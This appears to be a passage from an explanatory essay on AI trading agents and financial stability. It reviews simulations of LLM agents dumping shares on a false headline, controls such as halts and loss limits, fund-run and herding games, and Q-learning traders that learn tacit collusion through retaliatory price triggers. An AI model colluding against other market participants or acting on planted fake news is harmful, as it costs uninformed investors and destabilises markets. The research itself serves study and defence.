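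Each agent makes a decision every four minutes, which is how long a widely used academic trading program takes. About 93% of the agents see the false headline, and nearly all of those sell everything within one four-minute cycle. With 400 DeepSeek agents, that is about 112,000 shares. The agents sell less than the smaller program did, but they sell at 467 shares a second, so the formula predicts a 5.8% fall. The actual fall averaged 9.6% at its deepest, probably because the orders arrive in lumps of 300 shares while liquidity is thinning. The value traders then bought, and the price recovered within minutes.

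Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5%. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more agents, whichever of the three models they used. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. The price recovered quickly, but with 400 agents, the agents' investors still lost 5.2% of their holdings because the agents had sold most of the shares near the bottom.

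Falling prices could also set off the selling. When the larger program ran in a market with 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. This resembles a deleveraging cascade, except that no lender forced the agents to sell. The fall was 11.6% with 800 Gemini agents, and Luna agents did not deepen the fall.

These results rest on only nine answers per model in each market situation. The 17.3% figure was fairly stable, staying between 15.8% and 18.1% when Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random. The Gemini results were much less stable. Across the redraws, the chance that 800 Gemini agents would turn the smaller program into a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

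The price fell further when agents made decisions more often. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price drop under the larger program grew from 9.2% to 35.9%, because more of them sold while the price was still falling.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule that pauses trading in individual stocks, did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the false headline. The rule measures its 5% limit from the average price over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for that average to fall along with the price.

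A steady fall from $100 to $92 over four minutes illustrates the problem:

| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Average of the last five minutes | Lowest permitted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $96 | $99.20 | $94.24 |
| 3 | $94 | $98.20 | $93.29 |
| 4 | $92 | $96.80 | $91.96 |

The price loses 8% without ever reaching the limit. In the simulation, the limit probably did block some trades, since 400 DeepSeek agents lowered the price by 8.2% with the rule and 9.6% without it. But the price never stayed at the limit for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause. The rule worked better against the larger sell program, where it paused trading about twice per run and reduced the DeepSeek agents' crash from 17.3% to 12.9%.

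The real limit adjusts less smoothly than this table assumes. Under the LULD Plan, the average used to set the limit changes only after 30 seconds, and only if the new figure differs by at least 1%. Three and a half minutes into the steady fall, the price is $93. A continuously updated limit would be $92.67, but the real limit would still be based on an average of about $98, putting it at about $93.10. The price would therefore have hit the limit, and trading might soon have paused. Wang and Saxena do not mention this delay in describing their version of the rule, so their result may overstate how easily such a crash would get past the real one.

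### Stopping agents or selling their shares

Wang and Saxena also tested controls that act on the agents directly, without waiting for a language model to respond. An automatic halt blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, and a cap stops it from buying more than its original 300 shares. A news check makes agents wait for a second source before acting on a headline.

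| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit and cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt, loss limit and cap | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

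The figures are average maximum price falls. The trading halt works because it blocks most of the agents' orders before they reach the market. A few sales close together can trigger it, since one agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The loss limit acts later, because an agent can sell in response to the headline before it has lost anything. With this limit, 6% of headline runs still crashed.

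The outcome depends heavily on what happens when an agent reaches its loss limit. Wang and Saxena replaced the rule that stops the agent with a stop-loss, which sells its shares after a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares between them, and selling all of these at once would lower the price by $48 even at the calm-market impact.

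An agent can stop trading and hold its shares only if it has no debt. In October 2025, the liquidation engine acted as a stop-loss that leveraged traders could not switch off. Neither simulation includes borrowing, so neither shows that halting the agents would work in a leveraged market.

Halts also do little harm in this market because the value traders keep buying while the agents wait. If the agents were market makers, halting them would remove buyers, as happened when firms' systems paused in May 2010.

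A halt could trap investors when the bad news is true, so Wang and Saxena also tested a case in which the asset's real value fell by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the asset's new value, and their investors ended up worse off than if they had kept the asset. With the halt and loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This result depends on value traders who immediately know what the asset is now worth.

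### Risk rules in AI-managed portfolios

Kohli simulates ordinary savers whose AI agents can invest in 20 large American stocks. The agents follow equations and don't call a language model. Each agent's view of which stocks will do well combines a part common to all AI providers, a part specific to one provider and a part that reflects the client's circumstances.

A separate risk check runs every day. Half the agents use a volatility target, which cuts the client's stock holdings when prices swing too much. Three in ten use a loss rule, which halves the holdings after a 15% loss. The agents trade immediately, and clients are more likely to consult them after large market moves.

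Kohli compared these agents with a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that uses the same views and rules but reviews each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Kohli measured tail losses as the five-day price fall, caused by the agents' own trades, that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times the robo-adviser's, depending on how much of the market they managed. However, Kohli ran each case only three times, and at a 5% market share the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79. Constant monitoring therefore probably makes tail losses worse, but the effect could be small.

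### Different models under the same risk rule

Kohli's estimate that millions of clients amount to about 2.0 independent investors comes from this formula:

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H))

Here h, set at 0.4, is the part of each view that is specific to the client. The correlation between different providers' models, ρ, is 0.48, a figure Kohli took from Ross and colleagues. H, the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, is 0.66 because one company has about 80% of chatbot use. With ten equal-sized providers, H would be 0.1 and the number of independent investors would rise to about 3.1.

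That change had no measurable effect on market-wide tail losses. Suppose one model picks banks and another picks energy companies. Their clients hold different stocks, but each client has 60% of their savings in the stock market and a volatility target of 12%. When the volatility of both portfolios reaches 24%, both risk checks cut stocks from 60% of savings to 30%. The models' different preferences do not affect the size or timing of these sales.

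A variety of models can even make the market-wide fall slightly larger. When agents held strong views and managed 5% of the market, tail losses were 2.05% with fully independent views and 1.44% with a single provider. This happens because Kohli's model makes price impact grow with the square root of the orders waiting for buyers or sellers. Selling one unit of a stock with no other orders moves the price by √1 = 1. If four units are already waiting to be sold, selling one more moves it by only √5 − √4, or about 0.24. A single provider's clients crowd into and out of the same stocks, so in a market-wide sale many stocks already have orders waiting, and extra orders move their prices less. When Kohli made impact proportional to orders, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, so this is a weak reason to prefer a single provider.

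Concentration matters much more when one provider makes a mistake. Kohli made one provider's models wrongly pessimistic for five days and measured how far the market fell:

| Clients using the faulty provider | Fall in the market |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

When every provider made the same mistake, the market fell by about 1.2% whether or not one company dominated. Using many providers therefore protects a market against an error that one of them makes alone, but not against an error they all make.

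Kohli also recommends model diversity against crowding in individual stocks, but the simulation only modestly supports this. Switching to ten equal providers reduced the swings of individual stocks relative to the market by 1% in one test, which is too little to distinguish from zero. In another test, where agents held stronger views, it reduced them by 5%. Tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced them by 10% and 15%, respectively.

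### Varying when and how agents sell

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues mathematically that when many agents share a model, adding agents cannot remove the common risk, and that nothing substitutes for prevention. Kohli accepts that a shared model creates a common risk but finds that varying the selling rules reduces market-wide losses even when most clients share a model.

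| Remedy | Change in tail losses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% | 5 points |
| Strong random variation in agents' views | +12% | 4 points |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% | 6 points |
| Cap on AI orders when they become heavy | −35% | 4 points |
| Varied risk settings | −52% | 6 points |
| Spread sales, cap and varied settings together | −63% | 4 points |

The cap, a participation breaker, limits AI agents' orders to 10% of a day's trading once they pass 20%. It applied on nearly 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

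The best remedy depends on which rule triggers the sales. Where every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail losses by 65%, while slowing the sales cut them by only 19%. All the agents see the same jump in volatility, so it helps if they respond differently. Where every agent had a loss rule, slowing the sales cut tail losses by 34%, while the effect of varying the settings was too small to distinguish from zero. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, but each then sells half their stocks all at once.

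Wang and Saxena also found that spreading out sales helps, but less so with more agents. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed after the headline in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, and in 97% of runs with 600 agents. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

Model diversity helps when the models differ in what makes them sell, which is why the two studies appear to disagree about mixing models. In Wang and Saxena's market, a mixture of the three models reduced the larger crash from 17.3% to 12.8%. Each model in that market decides when to sell, and Luna does not sell just because prices fall. In Kohli's simulation, the risk check triggers sales regardless of which model the client uses.

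The results with the false headline support this explanation. All three models reacted to it, and a market with a mixture of them crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents, the same rate as a market of DeepSeek agents alone. The models differed in their response to another false news report, which had moved real markets in 2013. It crashed the simulated market every time with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents. Luna agents usually held their shares, and their stated reason was that the report needed confirmation, so a market of Luna agents did not react.

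Variety can also add a selling rule that was absent before. Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, including a long-term saver and a momentum trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this reduced headline crashes to 4% of runs. But 400 Luna agents had ignored falling prices under their original instructions. With the new personalities, some became momentum traders, and the smaller sell program led to a flash crash in every run.

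### Assumptions about buyers

The size of the simulated crashes depends heavily on how much buying each simulation assumes. When Wang and Saxena doubled the value traders' buying, the headline caused no crashes with 200 agents, and the larger sell program with 400 DeepSeek agents lowered the price by 8.6% instead of 17.3%. When they halved the buying, the price fell 31.6%. Their agent counts apply to a thinly traded stock. In a market ten times as deep, it takes roughly 2,000 to 3,000 agents for the headline to cause a crash.

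Kohli's square-root rule makes cascades fade, because each further sale moves the price less than the last. Under this rule, raising the agents' share of the market from 5% to 15% increased tail losses by only about half. When price impact was instead proportional to order size and every client had selling rules, tail losses rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share went from 5% to 20%.

The ranking of remedies depends less on the simulation's assumptions than the size of the losses does. Kohli's combined remedy reduced tail losses by 59% to 70% under 14 sets of assumptions. But when liquidity fell more sharply in volatile markets, prices in one of three simulated economies collapsed completely without the remedy.

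The speed of the crisis matters too. Kohli replayed past share prices with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points because prices fell quickly. In the slower crisis of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the final low was slightly higher.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) analyses rivals who change their strategy as the agents sell, which neither simulation includes. In its model, some traders always follow the last price move, and a profit-seeking rival earns more by trading ahead of them than by trading against them. Market makers steady the price at first. Once the traders following the trend have enough capital, all the market makers leave at once, and they return only after that capital has dropped well below the level at which they left. Value traders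 like Wang and Saxena's might therefore be scarce in a market without a known value.

Aldridge also shows why regulators could miss the danger if they look only at volatility. In Aldridge's example, two markets have the same volatility, but traders follow the last price move in one and trade against it in the other. A run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. Kohli's results fit this, since volatility was 19.5% without AI agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. An index based on the agents' total orders, market volatility and price impact predicted 56% of the variation in later tail losses across simulated economies, while provider concentration predicted none of it.

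### Agents trading at live prices

The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) treats such simulations as a source of hypotheses and notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of AI agents affect a market. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues came closer to real conditions in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026). They gave 200 agents from four model families $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026.

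Some agents made the same choices without any contact. All ten isolated agents running Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, five of them at the same price in the same second. In two of the four families, most groups that could exchange messages or notes had more stocks in common than isolated agents did. Communicating groups also sold at the same time more often.

The families still differed. GPT-6.1 Sol agents kept 82% of their money in a fund that tracks the American market, while DeepSeek V4 Pro agents kept less than 1% there. The agents' orders never reached an exchange, so one agent's sale could not lower the price for another.

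## Fund runs and herding tests with AI investors

The agents in those crash simulations sold because of a headline, a falling price or a risk rule. Investors can also sell simply because they expect others to. Economists study this with small games in which leaving early pays more when others leave too, and several researchers have replaced the human players with AI.

### A fund that investors can leave early

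A mutual fund pools its investors' money to buy assets. Investors can redeem their shares in the fund for cash. To raise that cash, the fund may have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the investors who stay bear the cost. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, turns a standard model of such a fund into a test for AI investors.

Their fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays:

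2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of other investors who redeem. The 1.25 reflects the cost of a hurried sale, in which the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying, θ = 0.45 | θ = 0.60 | θ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
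| 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

Below a θ of 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying is best even if all 29 others redeem. Between those values, the best choice depends on how many others redeem. At 0.60, an investor should stay if fewer than 20 others redeem, and redeem if more than 20 do. "All stay" and "all redeem" are then both equilibria, meaning no investor can gain by changing its choice alone. If all stay, everyone receives 1.20. If all 30 redeem, they receive 1 each and the other 20 investors receive 0.75.

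In theory, a little uncertainty determines which outcome occurs. If each investor sees only a private estimate of θ with a small random error, which economists call a global game, each should redeem when its estimate falls below a cutoff. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower, so it treats every number of redemptions by the others, from 0 to 29, as equally likely. Averaging the payoff over those 30 cases gives a cutoff of about 0.57. Runs on funds with a θ between 0.50 and 0.57 are panics, because everyone would have done better if all had stayed.

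### Trial and error against reasoning

Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning investors with LLM investors. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method in which an algorithm learns the value of each action from past rewards. Thirty Q-learners played 500,000 rounds without seeing the payoff formula, and the researchers repeated this training 25 times. The LLM investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, each of which read the rules and decided once. The researchers ran them three times at each of 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1.

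| Condition | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Only some redeem between 0.50 and 0.76 |
| θ known, default possible | Most redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Private estimates, errors up to 0.01 | Close to the theory | Close to the theory |
| Private estimates, errors up to 0.05 | Redeem more than the theory predicts | Close to the theory |

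Without default, the Q-learners switched between staying and redeeming at a strength of 0.558. At that strength, the two choices have the same average payoff if every other investor independently has a 50% chance of redeeming.

The LLM investors disagreed about what the others would do, even though all 30 were the same model with the same prompt. At a θ of 0.55, some stayed because they expected everyone to settle on the better outcome. Others redeemed because they expected a run, gave both choices equal odds or wanted to guard against the worst case. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, which left only tiny numerical variations between calls. These could change an answer only because the choice between staying and redeeming was so close.

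When Anand and colleagues removed every mention of funds and investors from the prompt, more copies expected the good outcome and fewer redeemed. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models cautious when a prompt mentions money. If so, the same caution could affect many investors' agents at once.

With private estimates, the LLM investors reasoned more alike, and all 30 now expected the others to follow a cutoff. In the round with a θ of 0.55 and estimate errors of up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The theory predicts about 22 redemptions on average, so the result matched it only loosely. Some copies explicitly recognised the problem as a global game, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same economics in training.

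Investors who agree on a cutoff can still run. With errors of up to 0.01, investors who all use a cutoff of 0.57 will all stay when θ is 0.59 and all redeem when θ is 0.55.

### The hot stove effect

To add default, Anand and colleagues made θ the probability that the fund's investments pay off. If the investments fail, investors who stayed receive nothing. The average payoff from staying is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour, and the LLM investors hardly changed theirs. In their written reasoning, they also calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying and redeeming equally good.

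The Q-learners, by contrast, redeemed even when staying was clearly better. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

After each round, a Q-learner updates its estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest reward

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so the estimate for staying fluctuates around 1.6, well above the 1 for redeeming. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, and five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but a streak that long will probably occur over thousands of rounds.

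Redeeming then looks better, so the investor redeems, collects 1 each time and learns nothing more about staying. It would have to stay and get one good result to lift its estimate back to 1.05. It often stays early in training, because Q-learners begin by choosing at random. By the end, they choose at random less than 1% of the time, so the mistake can persist. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an investor that overrates staying keeps staying and learns what it pays.

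The error also spreads, because each investor that leaves lowers the return on staying for the rest. Once the other 29 have left, staying still pays 1.05 on average, but a single default is enough to push an estimate of that return below 1.

Smaller losses reduced the problem. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 after a default, with the payoff in good times lowered to keep the average the same, the θ at which Q-learners stopped redeeming fell by about 0.20. In the example, redeeming would then look better only after 12 defaults in a row. Adding a risk that the fund would run out of cash made the problem worse, and Q-learners redeemed up to a θ of about 0.95.

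Slower learning helped too, though Anand and colleagues think it only postpones the run. The delay could be very long. If each new reward counted for 1% of the estimate instead of 10%, the investor in the example would need 47 defaults in a row. A firm could also keep its algorithm experimenting in simulation, where a default loses no real money. The bias is therefore a risk of one way of training, and firms that know about it can train differently.

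### Q-learners that attack a currency

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, tested whether Q-learners can start a crisis for profit. Two traders each decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. An attack costs 18. In the range that matters most, an attack succeeds only if both traders attack, and each then gains θ, the pressure on the currency. A trader who attacks alone loses 18, and one who does nothing earns 0.

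When θ stayed fixed throughout training, the Q-learners usually attacked together if it was above 36 and rarely did if it was below. They again behaved as if the other trader had a 50% chance of attacking. An attack that succeeds half the time earns θ/2 − 18 on average, which is positive only when θ is above 36. In a similar experiment with people, both players chose the risky action only about 12% of the time. The algorithms had an advantage in this comparison because they trained for at least 10,000 rounds.

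Traders that reacted more strongly to each new result attacked only at a higher θ, about 40. This resembles the hot stove effect, but the safe choice here is not to attack. Overreacting to losses while learning can therefore cause a run on a fund but protect a currency.

Yang also showed the traders a random number unrelated to the currency. When both saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. Yang concludes that they coordinated on noise, but traders that ignored the number would also have attacked every time, because a joint attack was profitable on average. When the traders saw separate random numbers, some attacked when their number was low and held back when it was high, which is better evidence that noise misled them.

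### Whether language models follow the crowd

In economics, herding means setting aside one's own information to copy others. In a study published by the Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 herding experiment with AI models instead of people. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They traded one after another in groups of eight and could see the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

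In one version, the price adjusted fully after every trade, so following one's own signal was always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models traded the same way whatever their signal in about 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd. In another version, the price adjusted slowly, so copying others was sometimes best. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, although herding would have been better in more than a third of cases.

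The models' explanations suggest that they mostly overlooked what other people's trades revealed. In one case, several sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal still bought, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30. But the earlier sales were also evidence that the asset was worthless, and the price and the bad signal together implied a value of about 7. Agents like this would be slow to join a bubble, but they would also ignore a justified warning from other traders.

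The models' reluctance to herd also depended on their instructions. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance.

Agents can also fail together without copying anyone. The original experiment used white for good signals and blue for bad ones. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake, so newer models may avoid it.

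Other experiments disagree about how closely LLM traders resemble human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found weaker bubbles than people usually produce, while *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found biases very similar to those of human investors.

### Common data and sudden crises

Hansen and Lee deliberately left aside the risk that many firms will use similar models. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, build a theoretical model around that risk. They argue that AI makes the shift from calm to crisis more abrupt because it processes information better, relies on common data and acts faster.

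The fund game shows how better information could do this. Suppose all 30 investors use the cutoff of 0.57 and θ falls from 0.60 to 0.56. If their estimates can be wrong by up to 0.05, the share who redeem rises from about 22% to 62%. If they can be wrong by only up to 0.01, the share jumps from zero to 100%. With the less accurate estimates, the redemptions at 0.60 would have given regulators some warning.

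Common data, by contrast, can turn a partial withdrawal into an occasional full run. At a θ of 0.60, with independent errors of up to 0.05, about 22% of investors redeem. If they all buy their estimate from one supplier and keep the same cutoff, there is a 22% chance that everyone redeems and a 78% chance that nobody does. The average number of redemptions is the same in both cases.

Speed leaves the authorities less time to respond, but crises need not become more frequent. Up to a point, Yang's Q-learners attacked less readily as their private information improved, so better information might make crises rarer as well as more sudden.

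### Disagreement that does not last

The LLM investors' disagreement in the fund game is weak evidence that they would act independently in a market, because they decided once and could not respond to one another. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 LLM depositors 12 rounds to withdraw money from a bank that would have survived if they had left their money in. All the depositors in a simulation used the same model, and each could see the bank's finances from the previous round. Across seven models, the bank failed in 27 of 35 simulations.

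Withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, and the losses appeared in the next round's figures. Depositors who left early therefore gave the others a reason to follow. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was likely, so the 77% failure rate is not a forecast for real banks. But when they reran the experiment with four of the models under easier conditions, 17 of 20 banks still failed.

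Results differed greatly between models, and a model that is steady in one kind of crisis may not be in another. When DeepSeek agents acted as depositors, the bank survived all five simulations, while it failed every time with four other models. But when DeepSeek agents acted as lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, the company defaulted in all five simulations.

Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to keep their money in the bank. The simulation enforced these promises, although members could quit the coalition after giving notice. Early withdrawals had encouraged other depositors to withdraw, and early commitments similarly gave them a reason to stay.

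Real investors' agents would also have more in common than the players in these games did. Ross and colleagues found that different models' trades are correlated even after allowing for the gap between price and value. In an experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 27% changed the trade. According to the same survey, vendors update the models they host, so agents at many firms could change their behaviour at about the same time.

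Shared risk limits could end the disagreement even among agents that reason well. When θ is 0.55, staying in the fund is better if at most 13 others redeem. If a shared limit forces 14 of the 30 investors to redeem, staying pays 0.99 even if nobody else redeems. The remaining 16 should then redeem too, however optimistic they were before.

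## Trading algorithms that learn to coordinate

Rival traders might correct one another or fail together by accident, but they might also learn to compete less fiercely, at the expense of everyone else in the market. The AIs that Wei Dai worries about would do this by merging their goals, but simple trading algorithms may do it without communicating at all.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in a simulated market. In each round, traders buy and sell a new asset that lasts only until the round ends, such as an option about to expire. A few speculators know exactly what it will be worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of speculators and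 noise traders, but not who placed them, and raises the price when the total is larger.

Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, but two speculators know that this time it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
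| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

If each buys 4,000 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone, which is the competitive outcome. If they formed a cartel, each would buy only 3,000 and both would earn more, but the price would end up further from the asset's value. Either could then gain by secretly going back to 4,000, at the other's expense. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

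collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A profit of $17,500 each would score 0.75.

Each speculator used a Q-learning algorithm to choose one of 15 order sizes each round. The algorithm's inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It learned only from its own profits and had no access to rivals' orders. The researchers ran each market 1,000 times and ended a run only when no algorithm's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

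### Retaliation when prices are clear

In the quietest market described in detail, noise traders' orders were typically about a thousandth the size of a speculator's. Two algorithms trading there scored about 0.75 and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, each would buy 3,500 shares and the price would stop at $107. The gap between price and value would be $5 instead of $4, so the pricing error would be 25% larger even though profits rose only modestly.

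The algorithms had learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Both traded cautiously after a round in which the price had moved only moderately with the asset's value. If the price had moved more, both traded aggressively in the next round, which reduced their profits. A trader that abandoned caution would therefore gain for one round but earn less in the next.

Dou and colleagues checked this by adding an unexpected noise order after training. An order of 0.25% of a speculator's usual size caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all caused a similar burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker a round later. The researchers also forced one algorithm to trade aggressively for a single round. It earned more and its rival earned less, but afterward both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The strongest evidence was that the collusion score fell to zero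 when the algorithms could no longer see the previous price.

The algorithms learn to coordinate by trial and error, not by working out that retaliation would deter a rival. Early in training they all choose at random, and aggressive trading is the most profitable response to random opponents. As random choices become rarer, all the algorithms trade aggressively, and their estimates of what aggression earns gradually fall. In rounds that follow a moderate price move, that estimate eventually drops below the estimate for cautious trading. Once both algorithms switch to caution, they earn more and the price keeps moving moderately, which reinforces their caution. After a large price move, aggression is still the better choice, and the resulting aggressive trading punishes an algorithm that abandons caution.

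### Caution learned from bad luck

Price triggers stop working when noise is high, because speculators can no longer tell whether a rival or a noise trader caused a jump in the price. They also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors, even if noise is low. The market maker then concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so speculators have to keep their orders small to avoid revealing what they know, and prices mostly reflect noise.

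The algorithms still earned more than competitive profits in these markets. The cause resembles the hot stove effect among Q-learners in the fund game. If noise traders happen to buy enough to raise the price by another $10, two speculators who bought 4,000 shares each pay $118 a share for an asset worth $112, and each loses $24,000. If they had bought 3,000 each, they would have paid $116 a share and lost $12,000 each. After a few such losses, an algorithm stops placing large orders, so it gets no further results that could show the losses were due to chance.

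When Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade aggressively in a noisy market, it again earned more at its rival's expense, but the rival did not react. The first algorithm still went back to trading cautiously. The researchers call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the learned caution "artificial stupidity". Collusion was strongest when noise was very low or very high, and weakest in between.

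However the algorithms came to collude, more collusion meant lower liquidity, larger pricing errors and prices that reflected less of what the speculators knew. Information-insensitive investors had most of the losses. In the noisy market, they lost 88 units on average and noise traders lost 20, while each of the two algorithms earned about 54 and market makers broke even. Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion, since informed traders profit from uninformed ones even when they compete. In the quiet market, each algorithm also earned about 54, and would have earned about 49 if the two had competed.

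### More traders, less collusion

The number of speculators bears directly on the multipolar-balance argument. With N speculators, the orders that define competition and a cartel are:

competitive order = (value − usual value) / ((N + 1) × price impact)

cartel order = (value − usual value) / (2N × price impact)

Applied to the asset worth $112, they give:

| Speculators | Price under competition | Price under a cartel | Extra total profit from a cartel |
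|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $108.00 | $106.00 | 12.5% |
| 4 | $109.60 | $106.00 | 56% |
| 9 | $110.80 | $106.00 | 178% |

More speculators thus make competition better for everyone else, but they also make a cartel more tempting. Collusion nevertheless declined when Dou and colleagues increased the number of algorithms in their simulations from two to nine. In the noisy market, the collusion score fell as the number rose, and in the quiet market it fell from four traders upwards. Prices also became more accurate. Dou and colleagues wrote in a March 2025 draft that the score rose in the noisy market, but this contradicted the draft's theory, and they corrected it in the July version.

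This is good evidence for the multipolar-balance argument. In a deleveraging cascade, splitting the same holdings among more funds changes nothing, but here extra competitors help even though they all run the same algorithm with the same settings. However, each competitor learns separately. Nine firms that rented one trained system might behave more like a single trader, and according to the March draft, firms often build their systems on similar underlying models.

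Collusion can also raise profits by more even when the score falls, because the possible gain grows with the number of traders. By the formulas above, a score of 0.2 among nine traders would raise their profits by 36%, while a score of 0.75 between two traders would raise profits by only 9%.

New traders could also limit collusion. If two speculators buy 3,000 shares each, a third who knows the asset's value can buy 3,000 more. The price rises to $109, the newcomer earns $9,000, and the other two earn half as much as before. The simulations fix the number of traders, so they don't test whether collusion would attract such a competitor.

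### Bubbles built and unwound together

The colluding algorithms in the first study keep prices from moving far enough, but those in a second study by the same economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), push prices too far. The algorithms in the second study have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later prices and profits. The market contains a few informed speculators, trend-followers who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited capital.

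Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), outlines how the speculators profit. With illustrative prices, one cycle could go like this:

1. Good news raises the asset's value from $100 to $110, and the speculators learn of it first.
2. They buy together until the price reaches $114, paying $107 a share on average.
3. Trend-followers react to the rise and push the price to $124. Arbitrageurs can see that this is too high, but cannot afford to sell enough to stop it.
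4. The speculators sell everything they bought, at $117 on average. If their sales lower the price as much as their purchases raised it, it falls by $14, back to the asset's value of $110.

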